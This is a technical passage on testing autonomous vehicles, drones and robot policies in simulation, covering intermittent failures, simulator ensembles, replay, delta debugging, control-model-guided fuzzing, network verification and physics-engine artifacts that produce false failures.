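The simplest fix is to repeat each run and use the average. Four runs per scene halve the standard deviation of the average to 0.15 seconds, and the lowest of 100 averages would then be about 1.62 seconds instead of 1.25. This takes 400 simulations instead of 100, which can be too slow when each run takes minutes. Running every scene once and then repeating only the ten lowest, four times each, takes 140 simulations. The new average has to leave out the first reading, because that reading was low partly by luck.

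For finding accidents, the share of runs that fail or come very close is a better target than the average. Suppose one scene has an average minimum TTC of 1.5 seconds and hardly varies, while another averages 2.0 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the readings follow a bell curve, the second scene drops below half a second in about 3% of runs. The first practically never does, even though its lower average makes it look more dangerous.

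Estimating how often a scenario fails takes many runs. If a scenario fails in three runs out of ten, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. With 30 failures in 100 runs, the range narrows to 21% to 40%. Ten runs can show that a scenario is sometimes dangerous, but they are too few to rank a scenario that fails in 20% of runs against one that fails in 40%.

Osikowicz and colleagues advise testers to measure how much results vary between runs of the same scenario before starting the main experiment, by running at least 30 random scenarios ten times each. At five minutes per run, 30 scenarios take 25 hours. Ideally, they say, a team would also repeat every scenario in the main experiment and compare the results with statistical tests, but they accept that few teams have the time.

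A classifier can help decide which scenarios to repeat. Amini and colleagues trained models to predict from a single run whether a test is flaky. Their F1-scores, which combine the share of flaky tests caught with the share of warnings that are right, were 85%, 82% and 96% in three set-ups, clearly better than those of a method that reran each test at least once. A fuzzer could use such a model to repeat only the doubtful cases, but the model would have to be trained on new repeated runs for each simulator and driving system.

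### Asking a second simulator

Another approach is to trust a failure only if it also occurs in a different simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) gives an example of a car on a 70-metre road with three bends. The car stays in its lane in the Udacity simulator but leaves it in two others, Donkey and BeamNG.

The tool MultiSim runs each new road in two simulators during the search. It favours roads where the car does badly in both and the two scores are close. The researchers count a failure as valid if it occurs in all three simulators. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 47% for a search in one simulator. An older method, which searches in two simulators separately and merges the results, reached 65%.

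On this measure, MultiSim improves substantially on a single simulator but only slightly on merging. Its larger advantage over merging is that it found up to 3.4 times as many valid failures. MultiSim found a valid failure faster than the older method when it used BeamNG and Donkey, but more slowly when it used BeamNG and Udacity.

Requiring two simulators to agree is a good way to remove failures that come from one simulator's physics or graphics, although both simulators can be wrong in the same way. But the check would also reject most of the car's intermittent failures. If a scenario fails in 30% of runs in each simulator and is run once in each, both runs will fail only 9% of the time. MultiSim's experiments don't show how serious this problem is, because they tested only lane keeping, where Amini and colleagues found the least flakiness.

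### Replaying the run

A single failure would be enough to start debugging if the tester could reproduce the failing run exactly. There are two kinds of replay, and the easier one is to play back a recording. *ISS-Scenario* (Li, Qin and Widdershoven, 2024) describes a test framework for CARLA that logs every test so that developers can replay and examine accidents. A recording shows how everyone moved and who hit whom. It can't show whether a repaired driving system would have avoided the accident, because the repaired system would drive differently and the recorded cars wouldn't react to it.

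To rerun the accident with everything live, the tester has to control the order in which the threads run. Chance and colleagues point to rr, a debugging program that controls this order by running all of a program's processes on a single processor core. This is slower than running them in parallel, and rr alone doesn't control the order of calculations on a graphics card, which does much of the computation in a driving simulator.

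For a software agent, the tester can record the reply to every tool call and play the replies back. This works until the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording, as a repaired agent probably will.

### Shortening a failing test when runs vary

Long tests leave more time for random events to change the result, and they are tedious to debug. Delta debugging shortens a failing input by removing parts of it and checking whether the failure remains. It normally runs the test only once after each removal, which is unreliable when the failure is intermittent. If a scenario fails in 30% of runs, a tester who removes an irrelevant part will still see a pass 70% of the time, and each pass would wrongly suggest that the removed part had caused the failure.

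Valle and colleagues replace the single run with repeated runs and a comparison of failure rates:

1. Run the original test many times, group the failures that look alike, and choose the most common group.
2. Cut off everything after the moment of failure.
3. Start the test halfway through what remains.
4. Run the shortened test 30 times. Accept it if it produces the same kind of failure at least about as often as the original did.
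5. If it passes this check, shorten it again. Otherwise put back part of what was removed, and continue until no further cut works.

In the paper's example, the rover's drive has 20 recorded points, and the rover leaves the track at point 17. The failure still occurs when the rover starts from point 9 or point 13, but not from point 15. It also occurs from point 14, so an engineer has to examine only points 14 to 17.

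Running every candidate 30 times is slow. A faster version runs each candidate once and carries on if the failure resembles the original ones. If the single run doesn't show that failure, it falls back on 30 runs, and if a cut proves to be a mistake, it returns to an earlier version of the test. This version had a lower median running time on all six full-day lift simulations, each with more than 3,000 passengers, but the difference was statistically significant in only two.

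Surprisingly, the shortened tests reproduced the failures more often than the originals did. They reproduced them every time in three of the six lift simulations. The median reproduction rate was also 100% on two of the three rover circuits, and above 80% on the third. Valle and colleagues suggest that a shorter run leaves less time for irrelevant differences to build up.

A shortened test can overstate how likely a failure is. Suppose the rover approaches a bend at a bad angle in 30% of full drives and leaves the track every time it does, so the full test fails in 30% of runs. A shortened test that starts from the bad angle fails in every run, because it skips the part of the drive in which the rover might have approached correctly. The shortened test is much better for finding the fault, but a tester who reported its failure rate as the risk would exaggerate the risk more than threefold.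 The tester should also report the failure rate of the original test.

### Discard it or report it?

Programmers have good reasons to distrust flaky tests, which fail at random. They waste time, and the fault may lie in the test equipment rather than the product. Amini and colleagues show a driving example where an equipment fault looks likely. The car drove normally in one run of a CARLA scenario, but in another run of the same scenario it became unstable for no visible reason, left the road, crossed a car park and hit a building. If a team investigated every such run, it would soon stop reading the fuzzer's reports.

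Still, testers shouldn't discard a failure just because it is intermittent. In another example from the same paper, the car sometimes hits a bicycle ahead of it and sometimes doesn't, and both runs look realistic. If slight changes in timing decide whether the car hits a cyclist, it has too little margin, because real traffic varies far more than a simulator's threads do. The argument is even stronger for a software agent. If it deletes the wrong customer's record in one run out of ten, the nine correct runs don't undo the harm.

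Fixing the random seed can hide a failure that occurs only in some runs. If Orona's lift program makes a bad decision with one random seed in five, a tester who always uses one of the other seeds will see the test pass every time, but passengers will still get the bad decision about a fifth of the time. A fixed seed is useful for debugging a known failure, but the search for failures should use several seeds.

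So anyone who wants to discard the failure should have to justify doing so. A good reason would be an identified fault in the simulator, such as the street barrier that cars can drive through or a collision that CARLA counts several times. Without one, the tester should report the failure along with the number of runs, the number that failed, and whether the failing runs look physically possible.

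The failure rate partly reflects the computer running the tests, so a crash in 30% of runs on a busy server doesn't mean a crash in 30% of such encounters on the road. The tester can get a more meaningful figure by finding out what varies between runs and making it part of the scenario. In one of the most variable scenarios in the later study by Osikowicz and colleagues, a car on the right cuts in front of the car under test. In some runs it pulls ahead first and causes a severe collision, while in others it is still behind when it cuts in, and the car under test recovers from a lighter impact. If the scenario set the gap between the two cars at the moment of the cut-in, the tester could vary it on purpose, find which gaps lead to the severe collision, and weight them by how often real drivers cut in that closely.

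## Learned policies without equations and simulators that err

If engineers know when a car starts to brake and how hard, they can calculate which gaps lead to a collision without running any tests. They can't do the same with a learned policy, because the simulator has equations for the physical car or robot arm, but nobody has equations for the policy that are simple enough to reason with. The simulator's equations also contain errors, so some of the failures that a search finds could never happen to a real robot.

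### A braking rule that algebra can check

Suppose a car drives at speed v towards a stationary truck and brakes at 5 m/s² as soon as the gap has shrunk to 2v metres. Braking to a stop takes v²/(2 × 5) metres, so the car stops with this much room to spare:

room left = 2v − v²/10

From 10 m/s the car stops 10 metres short of the truck, from 18 m/s it stops 3.6 metres short, and from 20 m/s it just touches the truck. From 21 m/s it hits the truck at 4.6 m/s.

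The formula shows that for every starting speed from 10 to 18 m/s, the car stops between 3.6 and 10 metres short, so no test in that range can end in a crash. Its slope, 2 − v/5, also shows which changes in speed bring the car closer to a crash. At 15 m/s the slope is −1, so driving one metre per second faster leaves about a metre less room. A fuzzer would need at least two runs to estimate this.

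The tester also has a lower bound for every speed between two tests, because the curve bends downwards everywhere and so never drops below the straight line joining the two results. If tests at 12 and 18 m/s leave 9.6 and 3.6 metres, every speed in between leaves at least 3.6 metres.

The method still works with small complications. For example, if the controller checks the gap only every tenth of a second, the car may travel another 0.1v metres before it brakes, and the highest safe speed drops from 20 to 19 m/s.

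### The same car with a learned controller

If a neural network that turns camera images into braking commands replaces the rule, the tester can no longer calculate where the car will start to brake. That may depend on the truck's colour or a shadow on the road, and neither appears in the formula. The car still needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so a crash is still unavoidable if the network hasn't braked by 40 metres from the truck. But if braking could start anywhere, the reachable states include both a safe stop and a crash at full speed, which is correct but doesn't help the tester predict which will happen.

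Two successful tests no longer guarantee success at the speeds between them. The network may stop in time at 12 and 18 m/s but not at 15, because at that speed it has to recognise the truck from a spot where the sun reflects off the tailgate.

A tester can partly work out which changes make a scene more dangerous. A network is a very long formula, so software can compute how its output changes with each pixel, as DeepXplore did. However, this slope is valid only for small changes to one image. To find out whether moving the truck a metre to the left is more dangerous, the tester would also need to know how the move changes every pixel, and how all the later images change once the car has reacted to the first.

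*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) uses this partial information to test a small wheeled rover that a network steers from camera images. The search adds circular patches of noise to the images and looks for patterns that change the steering a lot while covering few pixels. It chooses where to put the patches by computing which parts of the image influence the steering most, added up over a varied set of images. In the median search, 70% of the resulting patterns made the simulated rover leave its track, compared with 57.5% without this guidance, but each search took about 30% longer. The method finds sensitive pixels rather than dangerous scenes, such as one with a badly parked truck.

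Time-to-collision (TTC) is also less useful for predicting what a learned policy will do next. Under the written rule, a gap of 2v metres equals a TTC of 2 seconds, so at a TTC of 2.1 seconds the tester knows that the car will brake in a tenth of a second. With the network, two runs can both have a TTC of 2.1 seconds although the car is about to brake in one and hasn't detected the truck in the other, because TTC depends only on how the two vehicles are moving relative to each other.

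### Fuzzing with a control model

Many drones fly on hand-written control laws, so a tester can use the equations to steer a fuzzer. *ConTest* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for ArduPilot and PX4, two open-source flight control programs. Such programs have hundreds of adjustable parameters. A bad value that the program fails to reject may cause trouble only under certain flight conditions, which makes it hard to find by trial and error.

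ConTest uses Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to prove that a system is stable. A Lyapunov function turns the vehicle's state into a number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls while the controller works correctly. Suppose a drone is 2 metres below its target height and the controller halves the error at every step. The square of the error is a Lyapunov function, and it goes from 4 to 1 to 0.25. If a bad parameter makes the error grow by 10% per step instead, the number goes from 4 to 4.84 to 5.86. The tester can see the fault after one step, long before the drone hits anything.

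ConTest uses these functions both to detect bugs and to choose mutations. It found 253 input validation bugs, 58 of them previously unknown, and the vendors acknowledged 54. Wang and colleagues also prove a guarantee about how effectively it finds bugs, provided the control model's error stays within a bound. Engineers can estimate such a bound for a flight controller from the design and from test flights, but for a network that reads images, there is usually no comparable model whose error they could bound.

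Control models also contain simplifications that a tester can target. *Stress Testing Control Loops in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) uses control theory to generate tests that break design assumptions, especially linearised physics, which approximates curves with straight lines. A designer may, for example, replace the sine of a drone's tilt angle with the angle itself, in radians. The error is 0.5% at 10 degrees but 11% at 45, so a good stress test would make the drone tilt steeply. The approach exposed broken assumptions in a drone, a motor and an aircraft.

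### Testing at the critical distance

Equations for a vehicle's motion can also help to test driving software whose decisions are a black box. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) calculate the situations where the vehicle can only just proceed safely and place their tests around them. They divide driving into following a road, merging into traffic and crossing a junction.

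In this invented example, a car waiting at a junction has to cover 16 metres to clear it. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², this takes √(2 × 16/2), or 4 seconds. Another car approaching at 15 m/s covers 60 metres in that time, so the critical distance is 60 metres. The first car has time to cross only if the other car is further away than this.

If a test picks the distance uniformly at random between 0 and 200 metres, it has a 2% chance of being within 2 metres of the critical value. If the position of a car stopped beyond the junction must also be right to the same precision, the chance drops to 0.04%, or one test in 2,500.

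Li and colleagues tested Apollo, Autoware and the autopilots of the CARLA and LGSVL simulators, and found major defects in all four. The accidents happened mainly because an autopilot overestimated the car's abilities when switching from approaching carefully to crossing. Milder defects included waiting so cautiously that traffic would build up.

This method also helps to determine whether the autopilot is to blame for a crash. Every test starts from a state in which at least one safe response exists, so the crash was not inevitable. The same reasoning applies to learned policies, because whether a safe response exists depends only on the car's brakes and engine and on the other vehicles.

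The researchers' case for running far fewer tests doesn't carry over as well to learned policies. They argue that an autopilot that passes the most critical tests will also pass the less critical ones. They derive this from assumptions about rational behaviour that any well-designed autopilot should meet. A network trained on images may violate those assumptions. For example, it could judge a car at 60 metres correctly but miss one at 90 because the second car is white against a bright sky.

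### Learned models of the dynamics

When equations are missing, a tester can fit some to data. Coverage Explorer, which steers a system towards rarely visited states, fits a model that is linear but has more variables than the original system:

g(next x) = A g(x) + B u

Here x is the state, u is the input, and g is a list of quantities calculated from the state. The extra quantities let a linear model describe curved behaviour. Suppose a system follows the rules next x = 0.9x and next y = 0.5y + x². The second rule isn't linear, but if we add the quantity z = x², it becomes next y = 0.5y + z, and z follows the linear rule next z = 0.81z. This approach is named after the Koopman operator. Real systems can rarely be made exactly linear with a short list of quantities, so the fit is approximate.

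With a linear model, software can quickly calculate inputs that should bring the system close to a chosen target. Sheikhi and Bak fit the model to some random runs, use it to reach new states, add the new runs to the data and refit the model. They choose targets just outside the regions where they already have data, because the model's predictions are unreliable further out. Over four rounds, the coverage score of the training data rose from 272 to 2,241 for a simulated car and from 2,339 to 4,532 for an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

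This limits what a tester can learn about a policy from the model. If no run has shown how a robot reacts to a transparent cup, there is no data from which to predict the reaction. The benchmarks are also much simpler than a robot arm with a camera. The car has four state variables and takes acceleration and steering directly as inputs, so its model describes only how the car moves and doesn't include a driving policy. The aircraft system includes a neural network, but the network reads only a few numbers, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft. For a policy that reads images, the state would have to include everything in the picture that affects the next action.

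### Verifying small networks

Verification tools try to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a given range, so they could restore the guarantee for inputs that fall between test points. For example, a tester might want to prove that the collision-avoidance network never orders a sharp turn when the other aircraft is far away and flying in the opposite direction.

Many networks consist of neurons that output zero if their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. As long as no neuron switches between these two modes, the network is an ordinary linear formula. But n neurons can combine their modes in up to 2ⁿ ways, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Good tools rule out most combinations without examining them. Still, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. Sheikhi and Bak note that existing tools struggle with large and complex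 networks.

A quicker approach calculates only a range for each neuron, but the ranges grow too wide. Suppose two neurons both pass on the same number x, between 0 and 1, and the output is their difference. The output is always zero, but the two ranges alone give an output anywhere from −1 to 1. In a closed loop, each step starts from the range calculated in the previous one, so after a few seconds of driving the range may include a crash that can't happen.

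Policies that act on camera images add a problem that faster computers won't solve. The aircraft requirement is easy to write down because distance is one of the network's inputs. The equivalent requirement for a car would be to brake for every image that shows a pedestrian ahead, but nobody can define that set of images in terms of pixels. Researchers can prove that tiny changes to one photograph don't alter the output, but that gives little assurance that the car would brake for the same pedestrian in a different coat.

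### Failures that the simulator causes

Without equations for the policy, testers depend on simulation, so they have to check whether the policy or the simulator caused a failure. In October 2026, Zhou, Wu and colleagues published *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, an audit of simulated robot benchmarks. In one example, a policy correctly places a can in a basket and lets go. Within one physics step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 m/s although no part of the robot is touching it. The can flies out of the basket, and the benchmark records a failure by the policy.

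The cause is an error in PhysX, the physics engine behind several of these benchmarks. Part of its collision calculation ignores triangles smaller than a fixed threshold of about 1.7 square centimetres, including small pieces of a thin basket wall. The engine then detects an overlap between the can and the wall, typically of about 21.5 millimetres, when they are actually about 15 millimetres apart. It removes the whole overlap in one 4-millisecond step, which requires a speed of 5.4 m/s.

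The auditing tool, SimuGuard, separates such cases from real failures as follows:

1. It records the robot's commands and the position, speed and contacts of every object at each physics step.
2. It flags an object that starts to move at a contact faster than gravity or the robot's touch can explain.
3. It rebuilds the scene and replays the recorded commands from the start, reproducing the run exactly.
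4. It replays the run again with one setting changed, for instance a limit on how fast the engine may push overlapping objects apart.

On five tasks that involve placing objects in containers, 40 of one policy's 44 failures contained such an artifact. When the researchers limited the separation speed, 21 of those 40 runs passed. The limit changed no outcomes in 133 runs without an artifact, which supports the diagnosis. The benchmark's scripted demonstrations, which have access to the exact position of every object, failed in the same way. After the researchers corrected the size threshold in the engine, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs on these tasks, compared with 89 before.

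Artifacts occurred in 80 of 2,060 runs across all 50 tasks, or about 4%. They were much rarer in two benchmarks that use MuJoCo, another physics engine, occurring in 2 of 400 runs in one and 5 of 300 in the other.

The detector isn't accurate enough to delete failures by itself. When people checked its flags on two other benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, fewer than a third were real artifacts. The monitoring also adds two to three seconds of computing per simulated second in one of the simulators, so a fuzzer would probably use it only to re-examine failures.

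### Why a search may collect simulator errors

An average over ordinary runs understates the problem for a fuzzer, because a fuzzer outputs only failures. Artifacts occurred in 4% of the audited runs but in 52 of the 190 failures (27%).

The share of failures that are false also grows as policies improve. Suppose the simulator causes a false failure in 1% of runs. If the policy really fails in another 5%, one failure in six is false. If a better policy really fails in only 0.5%, two-thirds of the failures are false, although the simulator is just as accurate.

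Guidance could make this worse by steering the search toward simulator errors. Zhou and colleagues placed the can at 300 resting positions close to the one in their example, and PhysX threw it out in 91% of them. A fuzzer that found one of these failures would find many more by making small mutations. A surrogate model trained on the results would learn to associate baskets with failure. A coverage measure that records object positions or speeds would count the flying can as new behaviour, since no ordinary run contains a can moving at 22 m/s.

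The audit covered ordinary benchmark runs, not a fuzzer's queue, so it doesn't show how large this effect is. It does suggest a precaution that takes little compute: replaying each failure with a slightly different physics setting before adding it to the queue as a seed. A failure that disappears may still be real, because the policy may have placed an object badly enough for tiny differences to matter. But a person should look at it before the fuzzer does another hundred runs on similar scenarios.

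### Average scores and single failures

There is good evidence that simulation can predict how well a policy performs on a real robot. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of real tabletop scenes from videos and compared policies' success rates in the simulated and real scenes. Over seven tasks and five types of policy, the mean correlation between the two rates was 0.911, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation for PolaRiS, an earlier system, was more than 0.59 lower. A team can apparently learn a lot from a good simulation about which of several policies is best.

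The correlation is much weaker evidence about individual failures, because it compares only totals. Suppose three policies fail in 10, 30 and 60 of 100 simulated scenes, and each fails in the same number when those 100 scenes are run in reality. The correlation is 1. But if failing a scene in simulation makes a policy no more or less likely to fail it in reality, on average only one of the first policy's ten simulated failures will also happen in reality, so engineers investigating the other nine would be looking for faults that don't exist.

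On RoboDojo, the rank correlation between simulated and real success rates across eight models was 0.81, and it stayed at 0.81 after Zhou and colleagues removed the runs with real artifacts. The false failures were spread among the models in a way that left their order unchanged. In another comparison, of five models on container tasks, the errors changed the order. A different model came first in the original engine than on the real robot, while the repaired engine matched the real order.

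Averages also mostly reflect ordinary scenes. A fuzzer searches for rare cases where objects touch in awkward ways, and a simulator could be wrong about all of them without visibly affecting the correlation. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) list the effect of simulator accuracy on safety claims among the open questions of driving tests. They give an example of formal reasoning about how well simulated and real outcomes agree, which they describe as a first step.

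### Replaying failures on real machines

The direct way to validate a simulated failure is to recreate it physically. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) did this with a real car running Apollo on a test track. Five of eight track runs based on two scenarios that had failed in simulation were unsafe. In one, the car braked for a hesitating dummy pedestrian, then repeatedly crept forward and finally hit it. Of the runs based on scenarios that had been safe or marginally safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. The details could still differ a lot, as in one scenario where the closest distance was 5.85 metres in simulation and 1.94 metres on the track.

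Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, fuzzed the software of a search-and-rescue drone by switching flight modes at awkward moments. They tried to reproduce six of the resulting failures on a real six-rotor drone, and four recurred. In one, the drone switched rapidly between landing and autonomous flight, and the pilot had to step in to prevent a crash. The two failures that did not recur involved a geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone must not cross. The real drone handled both situations correctly, so the researchers attribute these failures to the simulator's model of the geofence. The drone's decisions come from hand-written state machines, so the study is stronger evidence for the simulator than for any method for learned policies.

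The rover experiment does involve a learned policy. Sohail and colleagues ran 60 of their noise patterns twice in simulation and compared each simulated run with the behaviour of the physical rover:

| | Physical rover left the track | Physical rover stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on | 28 | 31 |

When the simulation predicted a failure, it was right in 95% of cases, but predicting failure every time would already have been right in 72%, because 43 of the 60 patterns made the physical rover fail. When the simulation predicted safety, it was wrong in 28 of 59 cases, or nearly half.

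The simulated track was a large oval, while the physical one was U-shaped with tighter turns, which gave the rover less room to recover. The researchers chose different layouts to test whether the patterns worked on both. But a harder physical track makes simulated failures more likely to recur and simulated passes more likely to become failures, which is the pattern in the table. The accuracy of both kinds of prediction might be different on identical tracks.

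For robot arms, the closest evidence is the experiment with VLAMotor, in which the original policy failed in all 80 physical copies of simulated scenes. That shows the failures weren't confined to the simulator. But the experiment didn't include any scenes that the policy had passed in simulation, and the policy might have failed in physical copies of those too.

Practitioners seem to hold a similar view. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), people who test industrial robots said the failures a search-based tool found matched those they had seen on real robots. The recommendations still included retesting in the real world.

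Retesting every simulated failure on a real robot is rarely possible. In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) needed three to eight hours to run each additional model on a real pair of arms. Each model had 20 trials on each of four tasks, so a trial took roughly two to six minutes. At that speed, trying each of 500 simulated failures once would take 19 to 50 hours, plus the time to arrange 500 different scenes. Some failures are also too dangerous to repeat. Chambers and colleagues left out a fault in which the drone's motors kept running after landing, because landing in that flight mode could have caused a crash.
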